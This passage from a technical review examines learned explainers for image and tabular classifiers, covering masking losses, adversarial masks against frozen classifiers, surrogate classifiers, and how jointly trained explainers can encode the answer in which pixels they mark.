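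The earlier losses are computed from a single mask per picture, and the experimenter has to choose how heavily to penalise its size. This loss needs no such penalty because the classifier scores masks of many sizes. Schinagl and colleagues use 16 steps per picture, because using more brought little improvement, and weight the two scores equally. They add a small term to discourage isolated peaks.

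These are some of the results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. LeGrad is a gradient method. TIS measures the effects of removing sets of patches, and MDA optimises deletion and insertion for each picture separately.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.400 | 0.006 |
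| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.17 |
| Explainer, one pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| Explainer, three extra steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.55 |

Among methods that don't adjust the explainer further, a single pass of the explainer has the lowest deletion score, but TIS has a better combined score without having trained on that score. After three gradient steps on the image being explained, the explainer overtakes TIS and still takes about half the time. The single pass improves on LeGrad's combined score by 0.07, a moderate gain over a fast gradient method.

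### Variants that score only the masked-in image

Some losses leave out the masked-out image and reward the explainer only for finding a sufficient region. In the example of the shape and the corner, an explainer trained with such a loss would mark just the corner if either one is enough for the classifier.

*TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2023) combines the classifier's hidden layers into a heatmap. The loss is 1.5 times the cross entropy between the classifier's output for the masked image and the class it predicted for the whole image, plus 2 times an area term and 0.01 times a smoothness term. The area term raises each mask value to the power 0.3, so a faint value of 0.1 counts as 0.50, half as much as a full value of 1. This pushes the explainer toward fewer, stronger marks. On ResNet-50, masking with the whole heatmap lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 7.8%,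 compared with 13.6% for Grad-CAM. With only the top 15% of pixels visible, the drop was 78.6% for both.

LTX also explains the classifier's own prediction. Barkan and colleagues describe optional terms for the masked-out image and for smoothness, but they use only cross entropy for the masked-in image and a penalty on the mask with a weight of 30. The penalty is the binary cross entropy against an empty mask, so a mask value of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a value of 0.9 gives 2.30. A single brightness value, learned along with the explainer, fills the removed parts. This avoids an arbitrary choice of black or grey, but it also means that the brightness can become whichever value gives the lowest loss.

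*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to text with a method called DiffMask. It removes as many words as possible while keeping the model's output within a set distance of the original, and replaces each removed word with a learned vector. A multiplier on this constraint rises while the output is too far off and falls once it is close enough, so the experimenter sets a tolerance instead of a weight for the mask's size.

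They also raise a serious objection to sufficient regions, which they call hindsight bias. Being able to remove part of an input afterwards without changing the answer doesn't show that the model didn't use that part. For example, a model has to decide whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. An exhaustive search finds that a single 8 is enough for the answer "yes" and discards everything else, but the model had to use all the 8s and 1s to get the answer right on the full sequence.

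DiffMask reduces this bias by restricting what the explainer receives. The explainer decides which digits to keep using only the model's early layers, before the model has counted anything. Those layers contain enough information to rule out the 3s and 7s, but not to pick a single 8 that would suffice, so it keeps every 8 and every 1. When De Cao and colleagues optimised the masks for each input separately, the results again resembled those of the exhaustive search. An image explainer with its own powerful encoder lacks this restriction and could learn to keep the equivalent of a single 8.

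### Training on the score used for evaluation

An explainer trained on masked images tends to do well when researchers evaluate it with masked images. This weakens the comparison with Grad-CAM's masks for cars, because Stalder and colleagues trained their explainer to keep the classifier's probability high after masking, while Grad-CAM had no such training. Similarly, Schinagl and colleagues trained their explainer on an approximation of the scores in their main results.

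*GRAIL* calls this teaching to the test and shows that the effect can be large. The method removes part of a signal by generating a plausible replacement, while its rivals use simpler fillings such as an average. A version of GRAIL came first on all six datasets when the researchers evaluated every method with generated replacements, but on none when they used a simpler filling. On one synthetic dataset, switching to the simpler filling lowered GRAIL's score from 0.872 to −0.184 and raised the best rival's from −0.114 to 0.568. The paper argues that the method still performs well under its rivals' filling on real heart recordings, but eight of the twelve rivals scored higher there.

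Training an explainer to optimise deletion and insertion would be fine if these scores measured faithfulness perfectly, because any explainer that did well on them would then be faithful. Schinagl and colleagues concede that the scores are only proxies and depend on what fills the removed parts. An explainer trained on them can therefore improve its score by learning to exploit their flaws, which a method that never trained on them cannot learn to do.

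To check for this, they evaluated the explainer with two scores that it hadn't trained on. ROAD fills removed parts with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, so that the outline of the hole reveals less. MAS takes account of the heatmap's values as well as their order. The results are for 5,000 pictures on which the classifier was confident:

| Score (higher is better) | Explainer, one pass | MDA | TIS |
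|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.716 | 0.624 | 0.565 |
| ROAD | 0.555 | 0.498 | 0.543 |
| MAS | 0.471 | 0.497 | 0.230 |

The explainer's lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012 on ROAD, and the explainer falls behind MDA on MAS. It remains competitive, so training on the score doesn't explain all of its advantage, though it probably explains part of it. MDA is a weak control because it also optimises deletion and insertion. Schinagl and colleagues also compare the masks with outlines drawn by people, and the explainer does almost as well as MDA, but this comparison only rules out masks that make no visual sense.

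Choosing which version of an explainer to keep can have the same effect as training. Ntrougkas and colleagues trained for eight epochs and kept the version that did best on their evaluation measures, though on separate pictures. Barkan and colleagues went further and chose a version while fine-tuning on each test picture, using a test that removes the most important pixels first and records how soon the predicted class changes. On a vision transformer, their explainer, LTX, scored 34% lower on that test than the best rival, where lower is better. On deletion, which they hadn't used for selection, the gap was 22%. On insertion for a ResNet, LTX scored 50.5, slightly behind Grad-CAM's 51.5.

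Schinagl and colleagues also tested explainers on classifiers they were not trained for. For correctly classified pictures, an explainer trained for ViT-B/32 had a combined deletion and insertion score of 0.650 on ViT-B/16, while the explainer trained for ViT-B/16 had 0.715. In the other direction, the loss was 5.5%. The researchers suggest that the two classifiers rely on similar evidence when they are right, and present the small loss as an advantage because it reduces the need for retraining. But it also means that an explainer can get about nine tenths of the score of one trained for the classifier without receiving any gradient from that classifier.

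## Masks that exploit the frozen classifier

A loss computed from masked images depends on how the frozen classifier scores images unlike any in its training data. An explainer can lower this loss by covering the evidence for a class, or by finding a pattern of mask values that disrupts the classifier's output while leaving the evidence visible. The loss may be equally low in both cases, but only the first method gives a faithful heatmap.

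### Why masked images are a weak point

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) point out that scoring masked images with the original classifier violates a key assumption of machine learning, that a model's inputs come from the same distribution as its training data. The scores can therefore be wrong even if no explainer is trained to exploit them. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classifies as "tumor". When irrelevant parts are blacked out, the model classifies the scan as "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An explainer trained to make the classifier stop predicting "tumor" could succeed on this scan by marking healthy tissue.

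Such errors tend to favour one class, an effect known as missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues measure it as the KL divergence between the predicted class frequencies for masked and whole pictures. If a classifier predicts "tumor" for 50% of whole scans and 10% of masked ones, the bias is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.37. Individual predictions can still be wrong when the bias is 0, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

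Training can also produce an adversarial mask, whose specially shaped pattern changes the classifier's output. Dabkowski and Gal show one that makes a barely visible change to a photograph of a tabby cat but stops the classifier from recognising the cat.

A simplified classifier shows how such small changes add up. Suppose it has only two classes, and the lead of "cat" over the other class (the difference between their scores) is a sum of contributions from 50,176 pixels, each proportional to the pixel's brightness. Half the pixels contribute 0.01 each, and the other half have negative contributions that nearly cancel these, leaving a lead of 4 and a 98% probability of "cat". A mask with the value 0.02 on the positive half and 0 elsewhere dims the positive pixels by 2% in the masked-out image. This lowers the lead by 25,088 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 5, and the probability of "cat" falls to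 27%. The average mask value is only 0.01, so a penalty on mask size does little to discourage this pattern. Real classifiers aren't linear, but they often behave approximately linearly for small changes.

Dabkowski and Gal thought it would be hard for a trained explainer to learn adversarial masks, because its own network makes some patterns more likely than others. This may help, but the next experiment shows that it isn't enough to prevent such masks.

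### Fixed and continually trained classifiers

Żołna and colleagues trained the same kind of explainer against a fixed ResNet-50 and against classifiers that kept learning. The explainer's loss used only the masked-out image. It rewarded the explainer for making the classifier undecided and penalised large masks, with the penalty set so that the explainer marked about half of each picture. The loss had no smoothness penalty.

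To train the explainer against changing classifiers, the program alternates between two steps. First, it gives the classifier a small training step on an equal mix of whole and masked pictures with the correct labels. Then it picks a classifier from a pool of saved versions, using the newest one half the time, and updates the explainer against it. If the explainer has found a pattern that only disrupts the classifier's output, the classifier can learn to ignore the pattern and use the evidence that is still visible. Masks that cover the evidence remain effective because they leave the classifier nothing to learn from.

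The localisation errors below are for two versions of the explainer's loss, one that makes the classifier's prediction uncertain and one that makes the true class improbable.

| Classifiers the explainer trains against | Undecided | True class improbable |
|---|---|---|
| Original only (fixed) | 53.5% | 75.9% |
| Original and latest | 41.3% | not reported |
| Latest only | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Pool, saved every 1,000 steps | 36.2% | not reported |
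| Pool, saved every 100 steps | 36.1% | 37.3% |

Ten runs of the best version gave errors between 36.0% and 36.3%, so chance can't explain the 17.4-point gap. Using only the latest classifier worked nearly as well as using a pool, so the improvement seems to come mainly from continued training, not from having many classifiers at once. The second loss did especially badly with a fixed classifier. Żołna and colleagues had noticed in early experiments that it produced adversarial masks, and that an explainer could lower it by shifting the prediction from one breed of dog to another.

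A faithful heatmap for the classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow would miss the bear, so a high localisation error doesn't prove exploitation. Żołna and colleagues ran a more direct test. They removed the marked pixels and filled the holes using a simple algorithm that inpaints from the surrounding pixels. Then they tested 37 classifiers, including 20 ResNet-50s trained from different starting weights and 17 standard networks.

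Most of the classifiers failed on the pictures masked by the fixed-classifier explainer, but filling the holes greatly raised their accuracy. Filling the holes didn't help with the masks from continually trained classifiers. The filling algorithm has no knowledge of cats or dogs and can only extend the remaining pixels, so the fixed-classifier masks must have left much of the evidence in the picture. They were also more ragged, with nearly three times the total variation, which made their holes easier to fill from nearby pixels.

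The test also shows that trying a mask on a second classifier may not expose the problem, because the explainer was trained against one network but its masks disrupted most of the others too.

### How much of the gap comes from freezing

Dabkowski and Gal got 36.7% error with a fixed ResNet-50, close to the 36.1% for continually trained classifiers. Their loss also scored the masked-in image, and they took several precautions against adversarial masks, including random fills and a smoothness penalty. But unlike Żołna and colleagues, they gave the explainer the true label.

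Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. A box covering the central half of every picture has an error of 46.3% in Dabkowski and Gal's paper but 68.1% in Phang and colleagues' paper, which used a different set of pictures. The 36.7% result shows that a fixed classifier doesn't have to lead to poor localisation, but not which approach is better.

Phang and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they trained both kinds of explainer with the same architecture and tuned the penalties for each. With losses on both the masked-in and masked-out images, they found these localisation errors:

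| Test pictures | Fixed classifier | Continually trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training set | 35.7% | 33.4% |
| Official validation set, final models | 39.7% | 35.8% |

The gap is 2.3 points in the first comparison and 3.9 in the second, both far below 17.4. The masked-in loss probably accounts for much of the difference. Phang and colleagues report that fixed-classifier explainers did extremely poorly when trained only on masked-out images, but about as well as their continually trained counterparts when trained only on masked-in images. There are fewer ways to preserve a prediction in an image that has lost most of its content than there are to break one.

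The remaining gap could arise without exploitation, because a particular classifier may use only part of an object, and a faithful heatmap would then match the box around the whole object less well. On Dabkowski and Gal's crop score, which measures whether a classifier recognises the marked area after cropping, the fixed-classifier explainer did better (0.07 against 0.13, where lower is better). This is weak evidence in its favour, because smaller boxes score better and the explainer's average mask value was 35.5%, compared with 47.1% for the other explainer.

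### A different classifier, a different question

Even if continual training removed every adversarial mask, its heatmaps would show something other than which parts of an image the original classifier uses. Suppose that classifier uses only the left copy in Żołna and colleagues' pictures made of two identical copies. The faithful heatmap marks the left copy, and an explainer trained against the fixed classifier can get a low loss by covering it.

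If the classifier keeps training, it next sees pictures whose left copy is missing, so it learns to use the right one. The explainer then has to cover both copies. Its final heatmap correctly shows everything that some classifier could use, but it is wrong about the original classifier, which never used the right copy.

Żołna and colleagues say they seek independence from a particular classifier as a way to improve poor masks, not as a goal in itself. But a hospital investigating why its own network missed a tumour needs masks that explain that network, not classifiers in general.

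Networks in practical use may rely on quite different evidence. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduce SEAMS, which searches for a small mask that preserves a frozen network's output on one picture. They compared masks for the same class from a vision transformer and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. The average intersection over union was 0.13 between the two networks, but about 0.6 between repeated runs on the same network. They conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence.

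The repeated runs show that the difference isn't just noise in the search. They don't rule out exploitation, because a weakness specific to one network could lead to similar masks in every run. In a sample of ten pictures, the masks also covered on average only between 1% and 2% of the picture, so much of the evidence that either network could use may have been outside them.

### Choosing what fills the removed parts

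The first remedy that leaves the classifier unchanged is to vary what replaces the removed pixels, because any fill can add evidence of its own. In Dabkowski and Gal's example, a green patch might resemble grass and raise the classifier's probability for animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. Filling with a blurred copy of the picture makes fine adversarial patterns harder to create, but it removes little from pictures that are already smooth, such as a seashore.

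Dabkowski and Gal report that switching randomly between blur and noisy colour greatly improved their masks, but they give no figures for the improvement.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Gur and Eliav, 2025) distinguishes three standards for a sufficient region: the prediction must stay the same under one fixed fill, under most fills drawn from some distribution, or under every fill within a set range. The last standard leaves no fill in that range for an explainer to exploit, but is very hard to verify for a neural network. Using random fills is an attempt to meet the second standard, and the result still depends on the chosen distribution.

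Trędowicz and colleagues show that the classifier's output can depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. SEAMS replaces them with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the picture. It also shifts, rotates and crops the result at random, so a pattern that works only at exact pixel positions fails. On ten pictures, the average probability of the class was 0.93 when blur filled the removed parts and 0.68 when grey did. For a spaniel, the probability was 0.93 with blur and 0.34 with grey.

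Trędowicz and colleagues attribute this to the mask's reliance on the coarse context that blur preserves, not to a defect in the optimisation. But this reliance changes what the heatmap means, because the marked pixels are sufficient only together with the blurred background. Testing the classifier on the fully blurred picture would show how much the background contributes.

They also tested whether the masks work on a network that played no part in making them. They kept the top 10% of pixels and filled the rest with ROAD, which estimates missing pixels from the remaining ones:

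| Pixels kept | Probability on the vision transformer | Probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS mask made for the vision transformer | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS mask made for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Random scattered pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |

The masks keep most of their effect on the other network, so they don't depend entirely on weaknesses of the network they were made for. But random pixels also do surprisingly well, because the fill can reconstruct much of a picture from evenly scattered points. The masks' advantage over random pixels is therefore much smaller than it appears from the raw percentages.

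A more elaborate method fills the holes with plausible content from a generative network. Phang and colleagues tested two such networks with explainers trained against a fixed classifier and found localisation errors of 39.4% and 39.6%, compared with 36.2% for a blurred fill and 36.1% for no fill. One of the networks had trained only on rectangular holes, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The other improved the crop score, so realistic fills may still be useful.

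Realistic fills can also hide what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier recognizes polar bears only by the snow around them, and a generative network has learned that polar bears always stand on snow. If the mask removes the snow, the network paints new snow around the bear, and the classifier still predicts "polar bear". The snow then appears unimportant.

*Activation-Deactivation* (2025) describes ConvAD, which avoids filling in removed pixels by switching off the parts of a convolutional network's computation that correspond to them. To test it, the researchers pasted each explanation's pixels onto plain backgrounds and onto pictures of other classes, then checked whether the classifier still gave the original answer. ConvAD's explanations passed more often than those computed with any of the masking colours tested.

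In one example, the classifier labels every method's explanation "platypus", but only ConvAD's contains any part of the animal. The others may exploit the fill, or they may show background that the classifier uses. The pasting test helps separate these possibilities, because evidence the classifier relies on should often keep working in new surroundings. The test is easier to pass with plain backgrounds, because the classifier's output for them is nearly flat and a little evidence is enough to determine the top class.

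### Smoother and coarser masks

A smoothness penalty discourages scattered patterns, but its effect depends on the formula. Suppose the half of the pixels with a mask value of 0.02 in the earlier example are scattered at random. About half of the picture's 99,904 pairs of neighbouring pixels then differ by 0.02. A sharp square mask with sides of 100 pixels has only 400 pairs that differ, each by 1. A penalty that sums the absolute differences is therefore larger for the scattered mask (about 1,000 against 400), while one that sums the squared differences is smaller (about 20 against 400).

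| Penalty | Faint scattered mask | Sharp square mask |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared differences | 20 | 400 |
| Sum of absolute differences | about 1,000 | 400 |

The squared version, used by Dabkowski and Gal and also by Phang and colleagues, penalises the adversarial pattern much less than the honest square. It works better against strong patterns than faint ones. The absolute version is better suited to faint patterns, at least in this example.

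Coarser masks limit both kinds. Dabkowski and Gal's explainer outputs a mask at a quarter of the picture's width and height, then enlarges it. If each mask value covered a 4-by-4 block of pixels in the example, the explainer could no longer dim the positive pixels separately, and most of the positive and negative contributions within a block would cancel. With the same maximum mask value of 0.02, the lead could fall by at most about 1 instead of 5, leaving "cat" with a probability of about 95%.

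A coarse mask can't precisely mark a thin scratch or a single whisker, even if the classifier relies on it. Smooth masks also don't reduce missingness bias. A large, smooth black area over healthy tissue can still change the classifier's prediction from "tumor" to "healthy". Żołna and colleagues describe smoothness penalties as symptom-masking, which is fair in this respect, although the penalties do make many of the worst masks harder to produce.

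### Correcting the classifier's outputs

Sridhar and colleagues correct the classifier's scores without changing its weights. Their method, MCal, replaces the raw class scores z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector. W and b, which contain only six numbers in a two-class problem, are learned from pairs of whole and masked pictures so that the corrected scores for the masked picture predict the classifier's answer for the whole one. They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of removed pixels, because the size of the bias depends on that proportion.

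On medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced missingness bias at least as much as retraining the model on masked inputs, though retraining did best on the brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias is often superficial.

However, MCal's correction is limited for a trained explainer because it receives only the class scores. If an adversarial mask produces the same scores as a mask that removes the real evidence, MCal corrects both sets of scores in the same way. It can remove a general tendency to answer "healthy", but it can't detect that a particular mask has left the tumour visible.

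### Training a surrogate classifier

A surrogate classifier is a second classifier that learns to predict from masked images. Once it is trained, the experimenter freezes it and uses it in place of the original to score masked images. Unlike a classifier trained jointly with the explainer, it can't adapt to the explainer's masks.

In FastSHAP, Jethani and colleagues train the surrogate in three steps:

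1. The original classifier f scores a whole picture x.
2. The program chooses a random set S of regions to keep and replaces the others with a value that never occurs in real pictures.
3. The surrogate scores the masked picture, and training reduces the KL divergence between the original's probabilities and the surrogate's.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the surrogate's output for class y becomes

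p(y | x_S) = E[f_y(x) | x_S],

which is the original's average output over all whole pictures that match the visible part. Suppose ten equally likely pictures match, and the original gives "tumor" a probability of 0.9 for seven of them and 0.2 for the other three. The surrogate's output should then be 0.69. Removing healthy tissue from a scan with a visible tumour should have little effect, because most scans that match the visible part would still lead the original to answer "tumor".

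The target in step 3 has to be the original classifier's output. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues train a similar network on the true labels instead. That works for finding which parts of a picture predict the label, but the resulting network contains no information about a particular classifier's mistakes.

The random masks used to train the surrogate also need to resemble those the explainer will produce. If they keep each feature with a probability of one half, a picture with 196 regions has 98 visible on average, with a standard deviation of 7, so training would almost never include a picture with only 20 visible regions. If the explainer then learned to show that few, the surrogate would again be given unfamiliar images. FastSHAP draws very small and very large sets of visible regions much more often. In theory, the distribution of masks doesn't affect what a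 perfectly trained surrogate learns, but it matters when training is limited.

Soft masks create a similar problem. If the surrogate's training images contained only fully visible or fully hidden regions, it was never trained on pixels dimmed by 2%. The experimenter can either restrict the explainer to binary masks or include soft masks in the surrogate's training.

Whether a classifier needs training on partial pictures also depends on how much is missing. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) compares ways of hiding patches from a vision transformer. With less than 25% of the patches missing, most methods changed the predictions only slightly. Attention masking prevents the network from using the hidden patches, but it still worked much better after the researchers fine-tuned the network with patches missing, so removing patches cleanly is not always enough.

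### How far a surrogate speaks for the original

A surrogate can match the original's outputs without using the same evidence. In the example with two identical copies, the original uses only the left one. When only the right copy is visible, the surrogate can still predict the original's output on the full image because the left copy is identical, so it learns to use either copy.

Suppose the original gives the class a probability of 0.9 when it has the left copy and 0.1 otherwise. The surrogate gives 0.9 when either copy is visible and 0.1 when neither is. Their Shapley values are then:

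| Classifier scoring the masked images | Left copy | Right copy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 |
| Surrogate | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The surrogate gives half the credit to a copy that the original does not use. Continual training makes the same kind of error in this example, although the surrogate stays frozen while the explainer trains. In the polar bear case, a surrogate could predict "polar bear" from the bear alone, because every bear in its training pictures stood on snow. An explainer trained against it could mark the bear and get a low loss.

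Jethani and colleagues consider this way of dividing the credit an advantage. Their explanations are meant to show how the original network's output depends on the information in each feature, rather than which inputs the network uses to calculate it. Such a heatmap can show which parts of a scan allow the network's answer to be predicted, but it can't show whether the network would fail without snow, because the surrogate treats bear and snow as interchangeable.

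High agreement between the two classifiers on ordinary whole pictures doesn't rule out this error, since both would label every bear on snow "polar bear". A better check is to test both on new, complete pictures that separate the cues, such as photographs of bears on grass and of snow without bears. If the original's answer depends on the snow and the surrogate's depends on the bear, the surrogate's heatmaps don't show what the original relies on. The surrogate is less likely to substitute one cue for the other when the cues vary independently in the training data.

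Bassan and colleagues change the classifier itself, training a network on masked pictures to output both a prediction and a small region sufficient for that prediction. This makes unfamiliar masked inputs less of a problem, but the region explains the newly trained network rather than one that someone may already be using. They also warn that masking arbitrary features during training may hide critical ones and reduce the model's performance.

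Even such a network may use different evidence to classify the masked picture than to classify the whole one. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) treats its masks as faithful to the masked prediction by design, but tests separately whether they also explain the unmasked one. On 500 ImageNet pictures, the masks did better than occlusion on insertion and deletion only after about 20% of the pixels had been added or removed. Occlusion therefore seems at least as good at ranking the most important pixels, which a reader of the heatmap would look at first.

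## How an explainer can carry the answer in its heatmap

An explainer processes the picture before deciding which pixels to mark, and it may work out the class in doing so. Its choice of pixels can then convey the class even if those pixels show almost nothing. This happens most easily in joint training, because the network that predicts from the masked picture can adapt to the explainer's choices.

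### A digit read from one pixel

In 2021, Jethani and colleagues tested several joint-training methods on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. In one of these methods, L2X (unrelated to LTX), an explainer marks a fixed number of pixels and a partner network predicts the digit from the masked picture. When the explainer marked a single pixel, the partner predicted the right digit for 96.0% of the test pictures, compared with 97.8% for a network that received whole pictures.

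The partner could do this because the pixel's position encoded the digit. The explainer recognised the digit and chose the position accordingly, and the partner learned which positions stood for which digits. A surrogate classifier trained on randomly masked pictures had no chance to learn this code, and it reached only 11.4% accuracy with the same pixels. Always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set, would do about as well.

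The other methods in the comparison marked more pixels. INVASE also uses joint training. REAL-X is the researchers' own remedy, and BASE-X is a jointly trained version of REAL-X that they built as a control.

| Method | Accuracy of its own partner | Accuracy of the surrogate on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
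| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For some digits, such as 1 and 7, BASE-X marked only a few pixels or none at all, so a blank heatmap can also be part of the code.

The same thing happened with chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's partner was right 75.0% of the time, but the surrogate was right only 54.0%, little better than chance.

### How much information a mask can carry

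Marking one of a heatmap's 784 pixels can convey log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, more than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. Marking two pixels allows 306,936 combinations, or 18.2 bits.

Jethani and colleagues' first lemma assumes that the picture fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than pixels, and that the penalty on the mask grows with the number of marked pixels. Under these assumptions, the best solution in joint training marks at most one pixel. The proof assigns a pixel to each class. The explainer classifies the picture and marks the pixel for that class, and the partner looks up which class the pixel stands for. One pixel is enough for perfect predictions, so marking more would only increase the penalty. Better training wouldn't remove the single-pixel heatmap, because the loss rewards it.

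Another lemma extends this to uncertain labels. Each mask can stand for a list of probabilities, so one position could mean "80% a 3, 20% an 8". Realistic uncertainty in the partner's predictions is therefore not evidence that the partner is using the pixel values.

Karner (2026), in *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI*, separates the two sources of information. Let S be the set of marked inputs, X_S their values and Y the output. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

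I(X_S, S; Y) = I(X_S; Y) + I(S; Y | X_S).

The first term on the right is the information in the visible values, and the second is the information added by the choice of inputs. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs that are each 1 or −1 at random. The explainer marks the first input if the product is 1 and the second if it is −1. The visible value is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the product is, so the first term is 0. The choice of input completely determines the product, so the second term is 1 bit, the most that any explanation could provide.

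L2X maximises the sum of the two terms, so its objective does not favour informative values over an informative choice of which values to show. Karner traces this to the original proof that L2X's explanations are optimal, which mistakenly treats the probability of the visible values as the joint probability of those values and the mask.

Small masks are the easiest for people to read, but they also seem to be the most vulnerable. Karner applied L2X to a linear model with 16 inputs, six of which had large, equal weights. When the explainer could mark at most three inputs, essentially all the information was in the choice of inputs. Once it could mark six, L2X did as well as explanations computed exactly. This result comes from a single simple model, but it suggests that an explainer gains more from using a code when its mask is too small to show all the evidence.

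### Inputs that decide which other inputs matter

A control-flow feature is an input that decides which other inputs determine the label. Jethani and colleagues use the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If a patient's level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the relevant evidence. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. When the explainer marks the heart imaging for some patients and the X-ray for others, the choice reveals the troponin level to the predictor trained with it. Marking troponin as well would add to the penalty without improving the prediction, so joint training favours leaving it out. Jethani and colleagues prove this in their second lemma for any decision tree whose branches end in different sets of inputs.

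They tested this on three artificial datasets with eleven random inputs. The sign of the eleventh input determines which of two formulas produces the label, and the two formulas use different inputs. A correct explanation always marks the eleventh input. The methods marked it this often:

| Dataset | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% | 100% |
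| 3 | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% | 100% |

In theory, the joint methods should never mark it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the exceptions to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X's fixed number of marks, which is sometimes one more than it needs. INVASE's partner also separated the two classes slightly better than REAL-X's on all three datasets, so a user who compared only the predictions would have chosen INVASE, whose explanations were worse.

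*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that the problem can occur even when the branches don't use different inputs. It studies switch features, which affect the output only through the range their value falls in. Suppose ice cream sells only on days of at least 25°C. The explainer can mark the temperature on cold days and leave it out on warm ones, and the partner learns that a missing temperature means a warm day. The predictions stay perfect, but the heatmap omits the only relevant input on every warm day.

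The explainer can mark the fewest inputs by omitting the switch whenever the switch is in its most common range. If 70% of days are warm, it can omit the temperature 70% of the time. Some solution can reach this rate, but training may not find it. In the artificial datasets, the eleventh input is negative half the time, so the explainer can omit it half the time. Over 20 runs per dataset, INVASE marked it about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. If INVASE had always marked it, its explanations would have included at least 99.8% of the important inputs, so this omission accounted for almost all the important inputs it missed.

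### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers all these cases. An explanation is encoding if the choice of marked pixels provides information about the label beyond what their values provide. Let v be a set of pixels, x_v their values, and E_v a variable that is 1 if the explainer marks exactly this set and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some set of explanations that occurs with more than zero probability,

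p(y | x_v = u, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v = u).

An explainer can carry the answer in its heatmap only if the values of the visible pixels don't determine whether it would mark exactly those pixels, and learning that it did mark them changes the probability of the label.

An explainer that always marks the same pixels can't encode anything, because its choice never varies. A choice that varies only with random noise doesn't count as encoding either. The outline of a mask may reveal that the image shows a giraffe, but this isn't encoding if the visible pixels are already enough to identify the giraffe.

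Puli and colleagues describe three types:

- In position-based encoding, the location of the marks stands for the label, as with the single pixel. Another example is an explainer that marks a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is.
- In prediction-based encoding, the explainer works out the label from the whole input and then marks whatever suggests that label most strongly on its own. Given "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", it might mark "terrible" to convey a bad review, although the word describes the day.
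- In marginal encoding, the explainer uses a control-flow feature to decide what to mark but doesn't mark the feature itself.

The label y can come from the data or from a model. To explain a frozen classifier, the experimenter takes y from the classifier's output probabilities, so the definition concerns the classifier's answer rather than the true label.

Passing this test doesn't make a heatmap faithful. If a classifier uses only the left of two identical copies, a heatmap that always marks the right one doesn't encode the answer, but it still marks the wrong copy.

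### Three bits

A small example from Puli and colleagues shows how marginal encoding works. Each input is three random bits, a, b and c. With probability 0.9, the label equals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. The explainer marks a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never marks c.

Suppose the explainer marks a, and a is 1. Anyone who knows the explainer's rule can infer that c is 1, so the label is 1 with probability 0.9. Without the mark, knowing that a is 1 gives a probability of only 0.7, because half the time c is 1 and the probability is 0.9, and the other half the label follows b and the probability is 0.5. The difference between 0.9 and 0.7 comes entirely from the explainer's choice of which bit to mark.

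The average cross entropy shows how training would treat c:

| Marked bits | Partner that knows the rule | Predictor that uses only the values |
|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | 0.325 | 0.441 |
| The same bit and c | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| c only | 0.693 | 0.693 |

With a jointly trained predictor, marking c never lowers the loss, so any penalty on mask size, however small, excludes it. With a predictor that uses only the values, marking c lowers the loss by 0.116, so the explainer should include c if the penalty per marked bit is smaller than that. If the penalty is between 0.116 and 0.252, the best explanation still marks only a or b, and so it is encoding. Keeping the predictor from learning the explainer's rule therefore doesn't guarantee that c appears.

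### Two ways to block a private code

REAL-X blocks the code by training the partner only on random masks, in which each pixel is visible with probability one half. The explainer trains against this partner, but the partner never trains on the explainer's masks, so it can't learn what the explainer's choices mean.

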